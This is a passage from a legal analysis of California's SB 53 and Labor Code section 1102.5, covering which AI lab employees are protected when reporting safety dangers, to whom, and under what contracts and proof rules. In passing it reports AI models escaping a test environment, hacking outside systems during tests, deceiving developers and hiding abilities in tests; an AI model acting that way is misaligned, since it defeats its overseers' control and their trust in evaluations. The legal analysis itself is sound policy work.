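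Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, point out that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive practices, which could include misrepresenting the safety of an AI system. Before 2026, an employee could therefore have argued that a false safety claim broke consumer-protection law. SB 53 gives her a much more direct argument, and it covers failures to act as well as false claims. The Institute for Law & AI slightly overstates the change when it describes this as the first time employees have had protection for correcting what companies publish about their safety frameworks and incidents.

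How much an employee can report depends partly on how the company writes its framework. SB 53 lists ten subjects that the document must cover, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight, but it mostly leaves the substance to the company. An employee can easily tell when a lab has broken a commitment to have an outside group test every new model for biological risks, but she will struggle to show a breach if the framework promises "appropriate" testing. A lab may also drop a commitment if it publishes the modified framework and its reasons within 30 days. This gives companies some incentive to promise less, although a vague framework may look bad to customers and regulators.

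False statements are harder to report safely than missing documents, because SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An employee may know that a claim is false without knowing whether the executives believed it. She has a much stronger case if she can show that she sent them the failed test results a week before they published the claim.

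Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so an employee may not know whether her company has filed one. Section 1102.5 protects her if she reasonably believes it has not. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident.

A lab usually has no duty to report a near miss, because the transparency duties treat a theft of model weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only once it has killed or injured someone. The main exception is serious deception of the developer by a model outside a test designed to provoke it. An employee who complains that the lab did not report a harmless loss of control will therefore usually have no breach of law to report.

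Employees outside the safety teams can also use section 1102.5 to report violations of the whistleblower provisions. For example, a human-resources manager can tell the Attorney General if she learns that a large lab has never set up its anonymous reporting channel, or that the lab fired a researcher for using the channel to report a catastrophic risk.

### Dangers that break no law

Section 1107.1 lets covered employees report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even when no one has breached any duty. Federal law for government employees uses almost the same words about danger but doesn't require a catastrophic risk.

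SB 53 does not define "specific", but a court will probably expect the employee to identify a model or practice and explain how it could cause the harm. A memo reporting that a named model gave accurate instructions for a nerve agent in nine of ten attempts would probably qualify, if enough people could be hurt, but a memo arguing that AI in general may end badly would not. The model does not have to be on sale, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers development, storage and internal use as well as deployment.

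The developer's work must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three listed things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control.

The definition sets no minimum probability, but the possible harm must be large enough and the risk must be material. A near-certain accident that would kill 40 people therefore falls outside it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000 people may qualify if a court considers a risk of that size material, even though the expected number of deaths is lower, at about 10.

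The billion-dollar alternative may help whistleblowers less than it appears to, because section 1107.1 requires a danger to public health or safety as well as a catastrophic risk. A model that might, without supervision, steal $2 billion from banks poses a catastrophic risk under the statute's definition, but a lab could argue that a purely financial loss endangers nobody's health or safety. The employee could reply that crime is a matter of public safety, and that the Legislature told courts to construe SB 53 liberally. The employee has the better argument, because the lab's reading would give the billion-dollar alternative little effect in section 1107.1. A fall in share value does not count towards the $1 billion.

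Three kinds of risk are excluded even if they are large enough. The first is risk from information that a model outputs, if the public can already get that information in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A lab might cite a chemistry textbook as such a source, but not a competitor's chatbot. If the danger is that a model can diagnose why a particular batch failed and suggest a remedy, a textbook with the general method is not obviously a substantially similar source.

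SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exclusion adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

SB 53's exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government matters more now that AI companies sell to federal agencies. Luskin objects that lawful government activity can still be deadly, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada. An employee who thinks a lawful military use of her company's model could kill thousands of bystanders has no protection under SB 53 for reporting that danger. If she reasonably believes the use is unlawful, she can report it under section 1102.5.

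### Uncertainty about the threshold

Luskin argues that whistleblowers would have to show a foreseeable and material risk, which demands more than a good-faith belief, and predicts that courts will dismiss many valid cases. This seems too pessimistic, because the employee only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the definition. California courts read the same phrase in section 1102.5 generously, and in *Contreras* and *Killgore* the appeals courts treated reasonableness as a question for the jury. An employer should therefore find it hard to end such a case early just by producing an expert who estimates fewer deaths.

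However, expertise could count against safety staff. The court in *Contreras* stressed that the employee was a layperson reading about the law. A researcher who has spent five years evaluating biological risks cannot expect the same leniency for a basic error in biology. Her best evidence will often be test results that predate the report and messages in which colleagues reached the same conclusion.

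The Institute for Law & AI argues more persuasively that the threshold will discourage people from reporting. AI risks are new and uncertain, and few employees can calculate how many people a model might injure. A court may eventually forgive a reasonable mistake, but the employee has to decide long before then whether to risk her job.

The threshold also fits poorly with the definition of a covered employee. Covered employees are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control that injures a single person. An employee may therefore be responsible for preventing an accident but have no protection if she warns about it. If the company fails to tell the state about the accident, she can report that failure as a breach of law, but only after someone has been hurt. The Institute criticises SB 53 for not protecting people who warn of critical safety incidents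 in advance, even through internal channels. That is right for smaller incidents, but section 1107.1 does protect advance warnings of catastrophic ones.

### Good faith and reasonable cause

Section 1107.1(e) requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company if they believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a catastrophic danger or a breach of the transparency duties. Section 1107.1(a) protects them against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe it. Reasonable cause requires objective grounds for the belief, in addition to the honesty that good faith requires.

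An employee can therefore use the channel as intended and still have no protection. Suppose a researcher reads one odd transcript, honestly suspects that a model is hiding its abilities during tests, and reports this anonymously. The company works out who she is and fires her for the report. If a court decides that a single transcript was not enough to support a reasonable belief in a catastrophic danger, she has no retaliation claim under section 1107.1(a), as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

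Her lawyers could also argue that section 1107.1(e) protects her, because it requires a "reasonable internal process" and a process is not reasonable if the company punishes people for using it honestly. No court is known to have ruled on that argument, and the company would answer that the Legislature dealt with retaliation in subdivision (a) and chose a stricter standard there.

The Legislature could have protected all good-faith use of the internal channel and kept the stricter standard for reports to officials. An internal channel is most valuable for early suspicions, when the evidence is thin and checking takes little effort, and a mistaken anonymous note to the company does less harm than a mistaken letter to the Attorney General. The argument for applying the stricter standard to internal reports as well is that a company may need to dismiss someone who repeatedly makes sincere but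 baseless accusations.

### Five warnings under both laws

In each case below, a large frontier developer in California fires a covered employee for writing to the Attorney General.

If tests suggested that a model could help someone make enough nerve agent to kill all 49 people in a small office, section 1107.1 would not protect an employee who reported the risk. The model's conduct is of a kind the section lists, but too few people are at risk. Section 1102.5 would not protect the report either, unless the lab had also broken its framework or misled the public. The Institute for Law & AI calls the threshold for the number of people at risk unprecedented and notes that New York's law can apply when only one person is in danger.

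Few real warnings will involve an exact number of victims. On a natural reading, the definition counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that would kill 20 people and seriously injure 40 meets the threshold. An employee who reasonably estimated 60 victims remains protected even if a later analysis puts the figure at 49. The threshold is most likely to exclude dangers that could clearly harm only a few people, such as an attack that could affect only one hospital ward.

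An employee may expect a model to help dozens of unconnected poisoners, each of whom would kill a few people. The total could reach several hundred deaths, but no single incident would come close to 50, so section 1107.1 probably does not protect her. She could argue that the model's release is a single incident that causes all the deaths. The section's wording does not favor that reading, because it ties the incident to what the model does, such as helping to make a weapon, and the model would do that separately for each poisoner.

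Harm spread over time or distance can still come from one incident. If a model acting alone attacked a software supplier and disabled equipment in 100 hospitals, the deaths would result from one cyberattack even if they occurred over several weeks. Other widespread harms don't qualify because the model's conduct is not on the statutory list. For example, the list does not cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people dangerous medical advice, even if many of them die.

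Suppose an employee believes that criminals could use a model to shut down a regional power grid. The Institute for Law & AI reads SB 53 as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, whatever its scale. That reading is clearly correct if a person chooses the targets and supervises each step. It is less clearly correct if someone types a single instruction and leaves the model to work for days, because the statute requires conduct without meaningful human "oversight, intervention, or supervision", and giving an order is not the same as supervising its execution. As models need less guidance, more attacks that humans start may fall within the definition.

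General retaliation law can protect an employee who reports an attack already under way, since hacking is a crime. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a California appeals court held that section 1102.5 covers reports of unlawful activity by third parties as well as by the employer. The court mentioned contractors and employees, but it reasoned that an employer may have a financial motive to suppress reports of other people's crimes. A lab may have such a motive when the criminal is a paying customer. Before an attack begins, though, the employee has only a danger to report, and she is unprotected unless the model would act without meaningful oversight or the lab has breached one of its own duties.

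The lab's published framework says that an independent group tests every frontier model before release. The employee learns that no group tested the latest one. She can rely on both laws, because both protect reports of a breach of the transparency duties. She doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous.

A colleague in the finance department could make the same report under section 1102.5 alone. Suppose he found no contract with or payment to any outside tester, nobody would explain why, and it later emerged that a university had tested the model for free. The framework would have been accurate and there would have been no violation, but he would still have a good claim because his mistake was reasonable. Of the five cases, this is the strongest for an employee, though it may also involve the least danger to the public.

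An OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July 2026 by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They consider it unclear whether an employee who had warned a government body beforehand that a model could escape would have had any protection.

Section 1102.5 probably would not protect an employee who reported the danger before the escape. There was no intrusion to report yet, and *Killgore* does not help when nobody has begun to do anything unlawful. The employee would need to report a breach already under way, such as a test run without the containment measures the company had promised in its framework.

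Section 1107.1 is more promising, because the model's expected conduct would fit two items on the statutory list: evading its developer's control and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The harm she warned of would also have to be large enough. If she warned only that the model might read files on another company's servers, she would fall well short of the threshold. If her tests gave her reason to think that it could spread through hospital networks or cause more than $1 billion in damage, the section should protect her.

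Protection should not depend on whether the feared harm occurs. The test in Sanchez was what the employee reasonably believed at the time of the report, and the same test under section 1107.1 would protect an employee who reasonably feared a catastrophe that never came. The company would still argue that a fairly contained incident showed her fears were exaggerated. But Merken and Scarcella report that Anthropic's Claude models also hacked into outside companies' systems during tests, so a lab can hardly call an escape unforeseeable. Employees who give such warnings now are therefore in a stronger position than anyone was before July.

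After an escape, the general law becomes more useful. If the models had exposed personal data, state breach-notification laws might require the company to tell the people affected, and an employee could report a failure to do so. But Merken and Scarcella found that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour in testing that causes no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. They also describe a US Senate proposal that would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their systems from causing harm. If Congress enacted such a duty, an employee who reasonably believed that her lab was testing a dangerous model without proper containment could report a violation of federal law under section 1102.5 without having to estimate how many people the model might hurt.

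## To whom an employee may speak, and what contracts may forbid

An employee who gives a well-founded warning to the wrong person can be left unprotected. Both California laws list who may receive a report, and the list is much shorter for dangers that break no law than for violations of law. An employee may also have promised her employer secrecy or agreed to settle disputes in private, and the two laws only partly override these promises.

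### Permitted recipients

The table shows to whom an employee may report if she has reasonable cause for her belief. It is based on FindLaw's text of section 1102.5 and the California Legislature's text of SB 53.

| Recipient | Breach of law (section 1102.5, any employee) | Lawful danger (section 1107.1, covered employees) |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Yes | Yes |
| A federal agency | Yes | Yes |
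| The Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No |
| Local police | Yes | No |
| A hearing in Congress | Yes | Unclear |
| A hearing in the state Legislature | Yes | No |
| The employee's manager | Yes | Yes |
| A colleague with authority to investigate | Yes | Only if the colleague is a covered employee too |
| A journalist | No | No |

Luskin complained that SB 53 leaves it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide from a California legal publisher, takes it to mean California's. That must be right, because the same section of the law directs covered employees to a hotline run by California's Attorney General. The US Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway, so an employee who reported to the wrong one would not lose protection.

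The omission of the Office of Emergency Services is stranger, because its staff already receive the companies' incident reports and should be among the officials best able to judge a warning. Section 1107.1 does not protect a covered employee who writes to the office about a danger that breaks no law, a separation that the Institute for Law & AI calls "perhaps unusual". The omission may be a drafting error, since SB 53 elsewhere lets "the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services" pass on reports from covered employees, which makes little sense if the office was never meant to receive any. An employee can avoid relying on that argument by writing to the Attorney General, who may forward her report to other state agencies.

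SB 53 does not define "a federal authority". The phrase plainly covers the FBI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. Both Luskin and the Institute doubt that it covers a member of Congress. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act names members of Congress, and California's legislators could have done the same. But they chose "authority" where section 1102.5 has "agency", and a congressional committee that can compel witnesses has authority in the ordinary sense. Writing to a single senator is riskier. SB 53 would protect an employee for sending a copy to the Attorney General, but the company could say that it fired her for writing to the senator.

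Section 1107.1 has no counterpart to section 1102.5's protection for testimony before public bodies. If a committee of the state Legislature asks a safety researcher about a danger that breaks no law, neither section protects her answer. Section 1107.1's list of permitted recipients also omits foreign governments. The UK AI Security Institute tests some American models before release, but a researcher who privately warned its staff about a danger that breaks no law would not be speaking to a federal authority.

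Inside the company, employees could overlook the requirement that a colleague who receives a report be "another covered employee". Staff with worries often go to a lawyer, a human-resources manager or a compliance officer, few of whom have jobs centred on AI incidents. A compliance officer who handles safety reports is arguably covered, because she addresses the risk of such incidents, but a human-resources manager probably is not. Writing to a superior as well avoids the problem. A board member should also qualify as a person with authority over the employee, although the text does not mention directors in this list.

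Neither law expressly protects an employee who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. Public disclosure calls for caution because a news story about how a model helps to make a nerve agent could help someone to make one, and a reporter cannot easily check a laboratory result. But the Institute points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. A researcher whose report of a lawful danger leads to no action therefore has no protected next step, a situation the signatories of the Right to Warn letter wanted to avoid. Federal labour law protects some public statements that workers make together about their working conditions, but it often does not cover warnings about danger to outsiders.

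### The anonymous internal process

Large frontier developers must run a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The company must update the reporter each month on its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share them with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

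To send monthly updates to someone who reports anonymously, a company needs a two-way channel, such as a website where that person logs in with a code. The quarterly duty makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a report and for a director to claim later that nobody had told the board.

The exception for accused officers removes the company's duty to show them the report, but does not forbid the company from doing so. If the accused is the chief executive, the company must still give the report to other officers, who work for the chief executive. An employee could argue that a process that allows these disclosures is not "reasonable", a term SB 53 does not define.

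The Institute raises the same difficulty about who runs the channel. In-house lawyers owe their duty to the company, not the reporter, and an executive in charge of the channel may be the subject of a complaint. The Institute also notes that SB 53 does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, who would often be easy to identify anyway. If five people test a model for biological risks and a report describes last Tuesday's test, their manager can guess who wrote it.

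If more people could use the channel, it would be harder to guess who made a report. SB 53 guarantees access only to covered employees, but companies may open the channel to everyone. According to the Institute, section 1102.5 should protect any employee who used it to report a breach of law, because the report would reach someone with authority to investigate.

Employees who report concerns inside the company risk retaliation. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who report concerns about AI, says that about 75% of the successful whistleblowers in the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2021 figures had first reported internally. Such people made up 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. If the two groups were comparable, reporting internally first would have carried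 about six times the risk of going straight to the regulator. They may not be comparable, since one consists only of people whose tips succeeded. Part of the gap also exists because an employer cannot punish someone for a tip it never hears about.

Employees who report only to their employer face more risk under some federal laws. The US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect them. Both California laws protect employees who report internally.

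### Notices, the hotline and the annual report

All California employers must display a notice of whistleblower rights, in type larger than 14 points, that includes the Attorney General's hotline number, according to CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*. A model notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations invites calls about possible violations of law. A safety researcher who read only that notice would not learn that she may also report some dangers that break no law. SB 53's separate notice for covered employees explains that right. A company that gives this notice by workplace poster must also give equivalent notice to new covered employees and periodically notify covered employees who work remotely.

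The hotline also takes calls about breaches of a company's duties to its shareholders, investors or employees, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7*. The Attorney General must refer each call to the appropriate government authority. Referral is harder when a covered employee calls about a danger that breaks no law, because it may be unclear which authority should handle it.

Section 1102.7 requires officials to keep the caller's identity, the employer's name and the information itself confidential, but only "during the initial review" of the call. The Institute therefore slightly overstates its case when it finds no confidentiality requirement in the channels outside the company. The Attorney General's office has sometimes read the rule more broadly. According to a National Law Review article, the office cited it in 2015 to refuse a request for records about the hotline, without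 quoting the words that limit it to the initial review.

SB 53 gives an employee less protection once the Attorney General passes her report on. The Attorney General may send it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, and must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not include the employee's identity. SB 53 does not require an employee to give her name, and if she fears exposure she can leave out details that only she would know.

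*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, also requires the Attorney General to publish an annual report to the Legislature and the Governor from 1 January 2027, with anonymised, aggregated information about the covered employees' reports the office has reviewed. Here the statute does expressly protect the employees' confidentiality. The report will be the first official evidence of whether safety staff use the dedicated provisions. It need not count people who rely on section 1102.5, such as the accountant who reports a false safety framework, or record how many reporters later lost their jobs. Because there are so few frontier developers, even a count could help readers guess who had reported what, so the first report may contain little detail.

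### What the companies have published

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an internal process but does not require them to publish the policy behind it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored the companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points. It drew on public documents and a survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | What is public | Score |
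|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A full policy, covering misconduct and AI safety | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | A short statement about employees' rights | 1.0 |

Missing information counted as zero, so a company can score low because it disclosed little or because its policy is bad. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, and its score relies on answers from the previous round, when it said it had a policy but did not publish it.

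The individual marks also need to be read with care. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes an Integrity Line through which the company can question a reporter without learning her identity. OpenAI got full marks for a separate route for complaints about executives, although AIWI could not find one in the policy (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026).

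OpenAI first published a three-page policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page one on 12 January 2026. The new version covers contractors as well as employees and tells them they may go to outside authorities, including Congress, without informing the company first. It also mentions using California's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues. In that respect OpenAI promises its staff more than section 1107.1 clearly guarantees. The AI Whistleblower Initiative judged that the revision at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, and called the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

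Under the policy, OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and ordinarily to give an update within 30. But those deadlines appear under the heading of misconduct, which includes breaches of law. For other AI safety concerns, OpenAI promises only to tell the person who raised them when it has finished its review, which it says is not a formal investigation. Dangers that break no law would usually fall into this second group, though SB 53 still entitles a covered employee to monthly updates about them.

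The AI Whistleblower Initiative also found no commitment to quarterly reports for directors or to an annual notice of rights. Neither omission proves a breach, because the company may provide both without describing them in this document, and a permanent workplace notice can replace the annual one.

Anthropic's policy, published in December 2025, covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Staff can report anonymously through an outside provider, NAVEX. Reports go to the executive responsible for the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. The AI Whistleblower Initiative praised Anthropic as the first large AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That praise is hard to accept in full because SB 53's requirement to run an internal reporting channel took effect two weeks later.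 At the time, the company had not published its policies on other misconduct.

Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation and covers its extended workforce, but Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google described its policy in survey answers, and Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, cited the company's openness about the policy as an improvement. Outsiders can learn a good deal from such answers, but an employee who needs to know her rights would be better off reading the policy itself.

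Meta told the Future of Life Institute, in wording close to SB 53's, that it was still developing a protocol for reports of catastrophic risk. All such reports would ultimately go to its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. If Meta is a large frontier developer, as seems likely, it has needed an anonymous process since January. Its existing complaints policy might satisfy the statute in the meantime, but that policy is not public. xAI says that its employees may tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". This is narrower than section 1107.1, which does not require a danger to be imminent.

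A published policy does not by itself give an employee grounds to sue. California courts sometimes treat a company's personnel policies as part of an implied contract, but employers usually add a statement that employment remains at will. A promise in a large developer's published safety framework is stronger. If the framework promises an independent review of staff concerns and the company skips it, any employee can report that as a breach of law.

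In interviews for AIWI's *AI Companies*, a large share of current and former insiders did not know of or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about it. People who talk to a whistleblower charity may be warier than their colleagues, so these answers cannot show how common the problem is. They do suggest one advantage of publishing reporting policies, since a worried employee could then read the rules without asking anyone.

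### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the company's governance team, had left in April without signing. He told The New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned, and that he was prepared to give it up.

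Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from the agreements, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, credited the company for the change but warned that staff might still fear being fired and sued for damages.

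In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports their claim that the agreements threatened penalties for people who took concerns to federal regulators and made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule already forbids anyone to obstruct reports to the agency about possible breaches of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement, but the rule does not help an engineer who worries that a model might assist a terrorist.

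### Silencing policies and silencing contracts

Section 1102.5(a) forbids employers to make, adopt or enforce a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents protected reports, but it does not mention contracts. An employee could argue that a confidentiality agreement every new recruit must sign is effectively a policy. Also, under California's Civil Code, a private agreement cannot override a law made for a public reason. It is harder to argue that an exit agreement negotiated separately by one departing executive is a policy.

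SB 53 removes most of this doubt for covered employees. Section 1107.1(a) adds "contract" to the list and forbids frontier developers from entering into or enforcing a contract that prevents reports about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the transparency duties. Because it covers enforcement, it should apply to agreements that employees signed before 2026. For reports under section 1102.5, such as those about fraud, section 1107.1(b) only forbids a developer to "enter into" a contract that prevents reporting. A covered employee whose older contract prevents reports of fraud must rely on the general law.

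These rules would have stopped only part of what OpenAI did. A promise never to criticise the company, with no exceptions, would stop an employee from sending a critical letter to the Attorney General as well as from giving a critical interview. A company can fix this by adding an exception for reports to officials and managers, but the ban on critical interviews survives because neither section protects them. In its survey answers, OpenAI described much the same arrangement, saying that its confidentiality clauses may limit some public disclosures but make exceptions for internal reports and for regulators. It also said that it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses unless both sides agree not to criticise each other.

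A clause that takes away a person's shares for making a report does not literally prevent the report, but a court would probably still apply the ban. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, and the threat of losing most of their savings would stop many people from reporting. The timing of the signature could matter more, because someone who signs an exit agreement on her last day is still a covered employee but may not be if she signs a month later.

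Since 2022, another California statute, section 12964.5 of the Government Code, has barred employers from using separation agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, whether to officials or to anyone else. A former employee who told a newspaper that her lab had broken SB 53 could cite the section against a non-disparagement clause, although the lab would argue that a misleading safety report is not the kind of act "in the workplace" that the Legislature meant. The section does not protect disclosures about dangers that break no law.

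SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal government body. If a defence contract forbade the lab's staff to discuss a project with state officials, the lab could argue that a researcher on that project is not allowed to write to California's Attorney General. That term would not obviously stop her from telling a manager or a federal authority, so the conflict should remove only part of her protection.

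### Trade secrets

Nearly everything a safety researcher might report about an unreleased model is confidential, and some of it will be a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. Section 1102.5(g) exempts from the general law employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets or of information covered by lawyer-client or physician-patient privilege. Read literally, this would let a lab fire an engineer for sending the state a test result that was a trade secret, even if the result proved that the lab had lied about its model.

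FindLaw's text of section 1107.1 has no such exclusion. The omission looks deliberate because much of the section follows the wording of section 1102.5. Other parts of SB 53 support that reading. The act exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests and tells the Attorney General to consider trade secrets before passing a report on. Those precautions would be largely unnecessary if employees could not include trade secrets in their reports.

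A covered employee who reports a breach of SB 53 should rely on section 1107.1 when her evidence is secret, even though section 1102.5 also covers the subject. An employee who isn't covered, such as an accountant or recruiter, has only the general law in section 1102.5 and would be wise to describe what happened without handing over technical details. Neither section gives employees general permission to copy files, and one who downloads a model's weights to prove that security is poor gives the company a good reason to dismiss her.

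OpenAI (2026) similarly forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. Its policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. The exception for protected disclosures is important, but an employee has to know the law to understand how much it permits.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 separately protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. This immunity also covers contractors and consultants. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that does not cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee in a federal trade-secret case.

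This immunity protects an employee from a trade-secret lawsuit but does not stop the company from firing her. It applies only when she suspects a breach of law. A researcher who sends the Attorney General secret test results about a danger that breaks no law may therefore have a good retaliation claim under section 1107.1 but no federal immunity if the lab sues her for revealing the results. She could argue that the lawsuit is itself retaliation, but no court is known to have decided whether section 1107.1 would defeat such a lawsuit. Consulting a lawyer first may not solve the problem, because the immunity for disclosures to lawyers also requires a suspected breach of law.

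### Compulsory arbitration

Many American employers require staff to agree in advance that a private arbitrator rather than a court will decide any dispute. Neither section 1102.5 nor section 1107.1 forbids this. Luskin counts this omission among SB 53's weaknesses and contrasts the act with a proposed federal bill that would void such agreements.

California could not easily have banned mandatory arbitration agreements. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce most arbitration agreements and displaces state laws that single them out. In 2019 California tried to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court held in *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023) that federal law displaced the ban. Congress can make exceptions, and it has made one for Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims. A researcher fired for reporting securities fraud can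 therefore take that claim to court, while one fired for reporting a catastrophic risk may have to arbitrate.

Arbitration does not remove the employee's rights under either California law. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000), the state's Supreme Court required a neutral arbitrator, adequate access to evidence, a written decision and the same remedies a court could order. The employer must also pay the costs unique to arbitration. But the hearings are usually private and the decisions bind only the parties. If most disputes under section 1107.1 go to arbitrators, the public may wait a long time to learn who counts as a covered employee or what makes an internal process reasonable.

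An arbitrator can also enforce a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, and Meta invoked the agreement she had signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's account. Her case did not concern AI safety. A covered employee at a frontier developer could resist a similar order if it stopped her from writing to the Attorney General, but neither California retaliation law would give her a right to promote a book.

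An employee's arbitration agreement binds only those who signed it, so California's Labor Commissioner can still investigate a retaliation complaint, and the Attorney General can still sue a large developer for breaching the transparency duties.

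## How retaliation is proved

A dismissed researcher has to connect her dismissal to her report, whether a judge or an arbitrator hears the case. Managers rarely write down that they fired somebody for warning a regulator, and the company holds most of the emails and reviews that could show why it acted. California therefore splits the question of motive into two steps and gives the employer the heavier burden. Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets this rule for the general law, and section 1107.1(g) applies it to frontier developers in almost the same words.

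### The two steps

The employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the decision, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The report need not have been the main reason. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision, for legitimate and independent reasons, if she had reported nothing.

A numerical example shows how these standards interact, though courts do not assign them percentages. Suppose a researcher writes to the Attorney General that her lab's safety framework is false, and the lab fires her two weeks later. Her manager had complained about missed deadlines before she sent the letter. The judge thinks it 70% likely that the letter played some part in the firing and 60% likely that the lab would have fired her over the deadlines anyway. The lab would win under the ordinary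 civil standard, which requires only that its defense be more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence requires a high probability, so 60% is not enough and the researcher wins.

An employer that meets the heavier standard avoids all liability. In *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024), a jury found that an employee's reports had contributed to the employer's decision, but that the employer would have made the same decision without them. A California appeals court upheld the judgment for the employer.

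The employer's reason must be independent of the report. A lab that fires a researcher for "disloyalty" because she wrote to the state is still retaliating. Breaking a rule against copying model weights is an independent reason, because the lab could enforce that rule even if no one had reported anything.

The employee must also show that whoever made the decision knew or suspected that she had reported. The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires can make this harder to prove. A researcher who stays anonymous is harder to punish, but if the company dismisses her anyway, it can deny knowing that she wrote the report. She may need access logs or messages to show that her manager had guessed.

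Section 1102.6 sets the burden of proof in both civil actions and administrative proceedings, while FindLaw's text of section 1107.1(g) mentions only civil actions. So if a researcher took a claim under section 1107.1 to the Labor Commissioner, no express rule would set the burden of proof. The Commissioner also might not accept the claim. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, which lists the retaliation laws that the Commissioner enforces, had no entry for section 1107.1 in mid-2026. But the section's rules on injunctions mention administrative proceedings, so the Legislature seems to have expected some.

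### *Lawson v. PPG* and the older federal test

For almost two decades after the Legislature passed section 1102.6 in 2003, some California courts ignored it and used the test from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 US Supreme Court decision about job discrimination. Under that test, the employee offers initial evidence of a link between the report and the punishment, and the employer responds with a legitimate reason for the punishment. The employee must then prove that this reason is a pretext, or a cover for the real one.

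Kruger (2022), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, ended the confusion. Wallen Lawson sold PPG's paint through Lowe's stores. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades customers had not ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice anonymously to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor directly that he would not take part. PPG stopped the practice after an investigation but left the supervisor in charge of Lawson, whose evaluations had fallen and who often missed his sales targets. Some months later, the supervisor and the supervisor's manager recommended firing Lawson, and PPG did.

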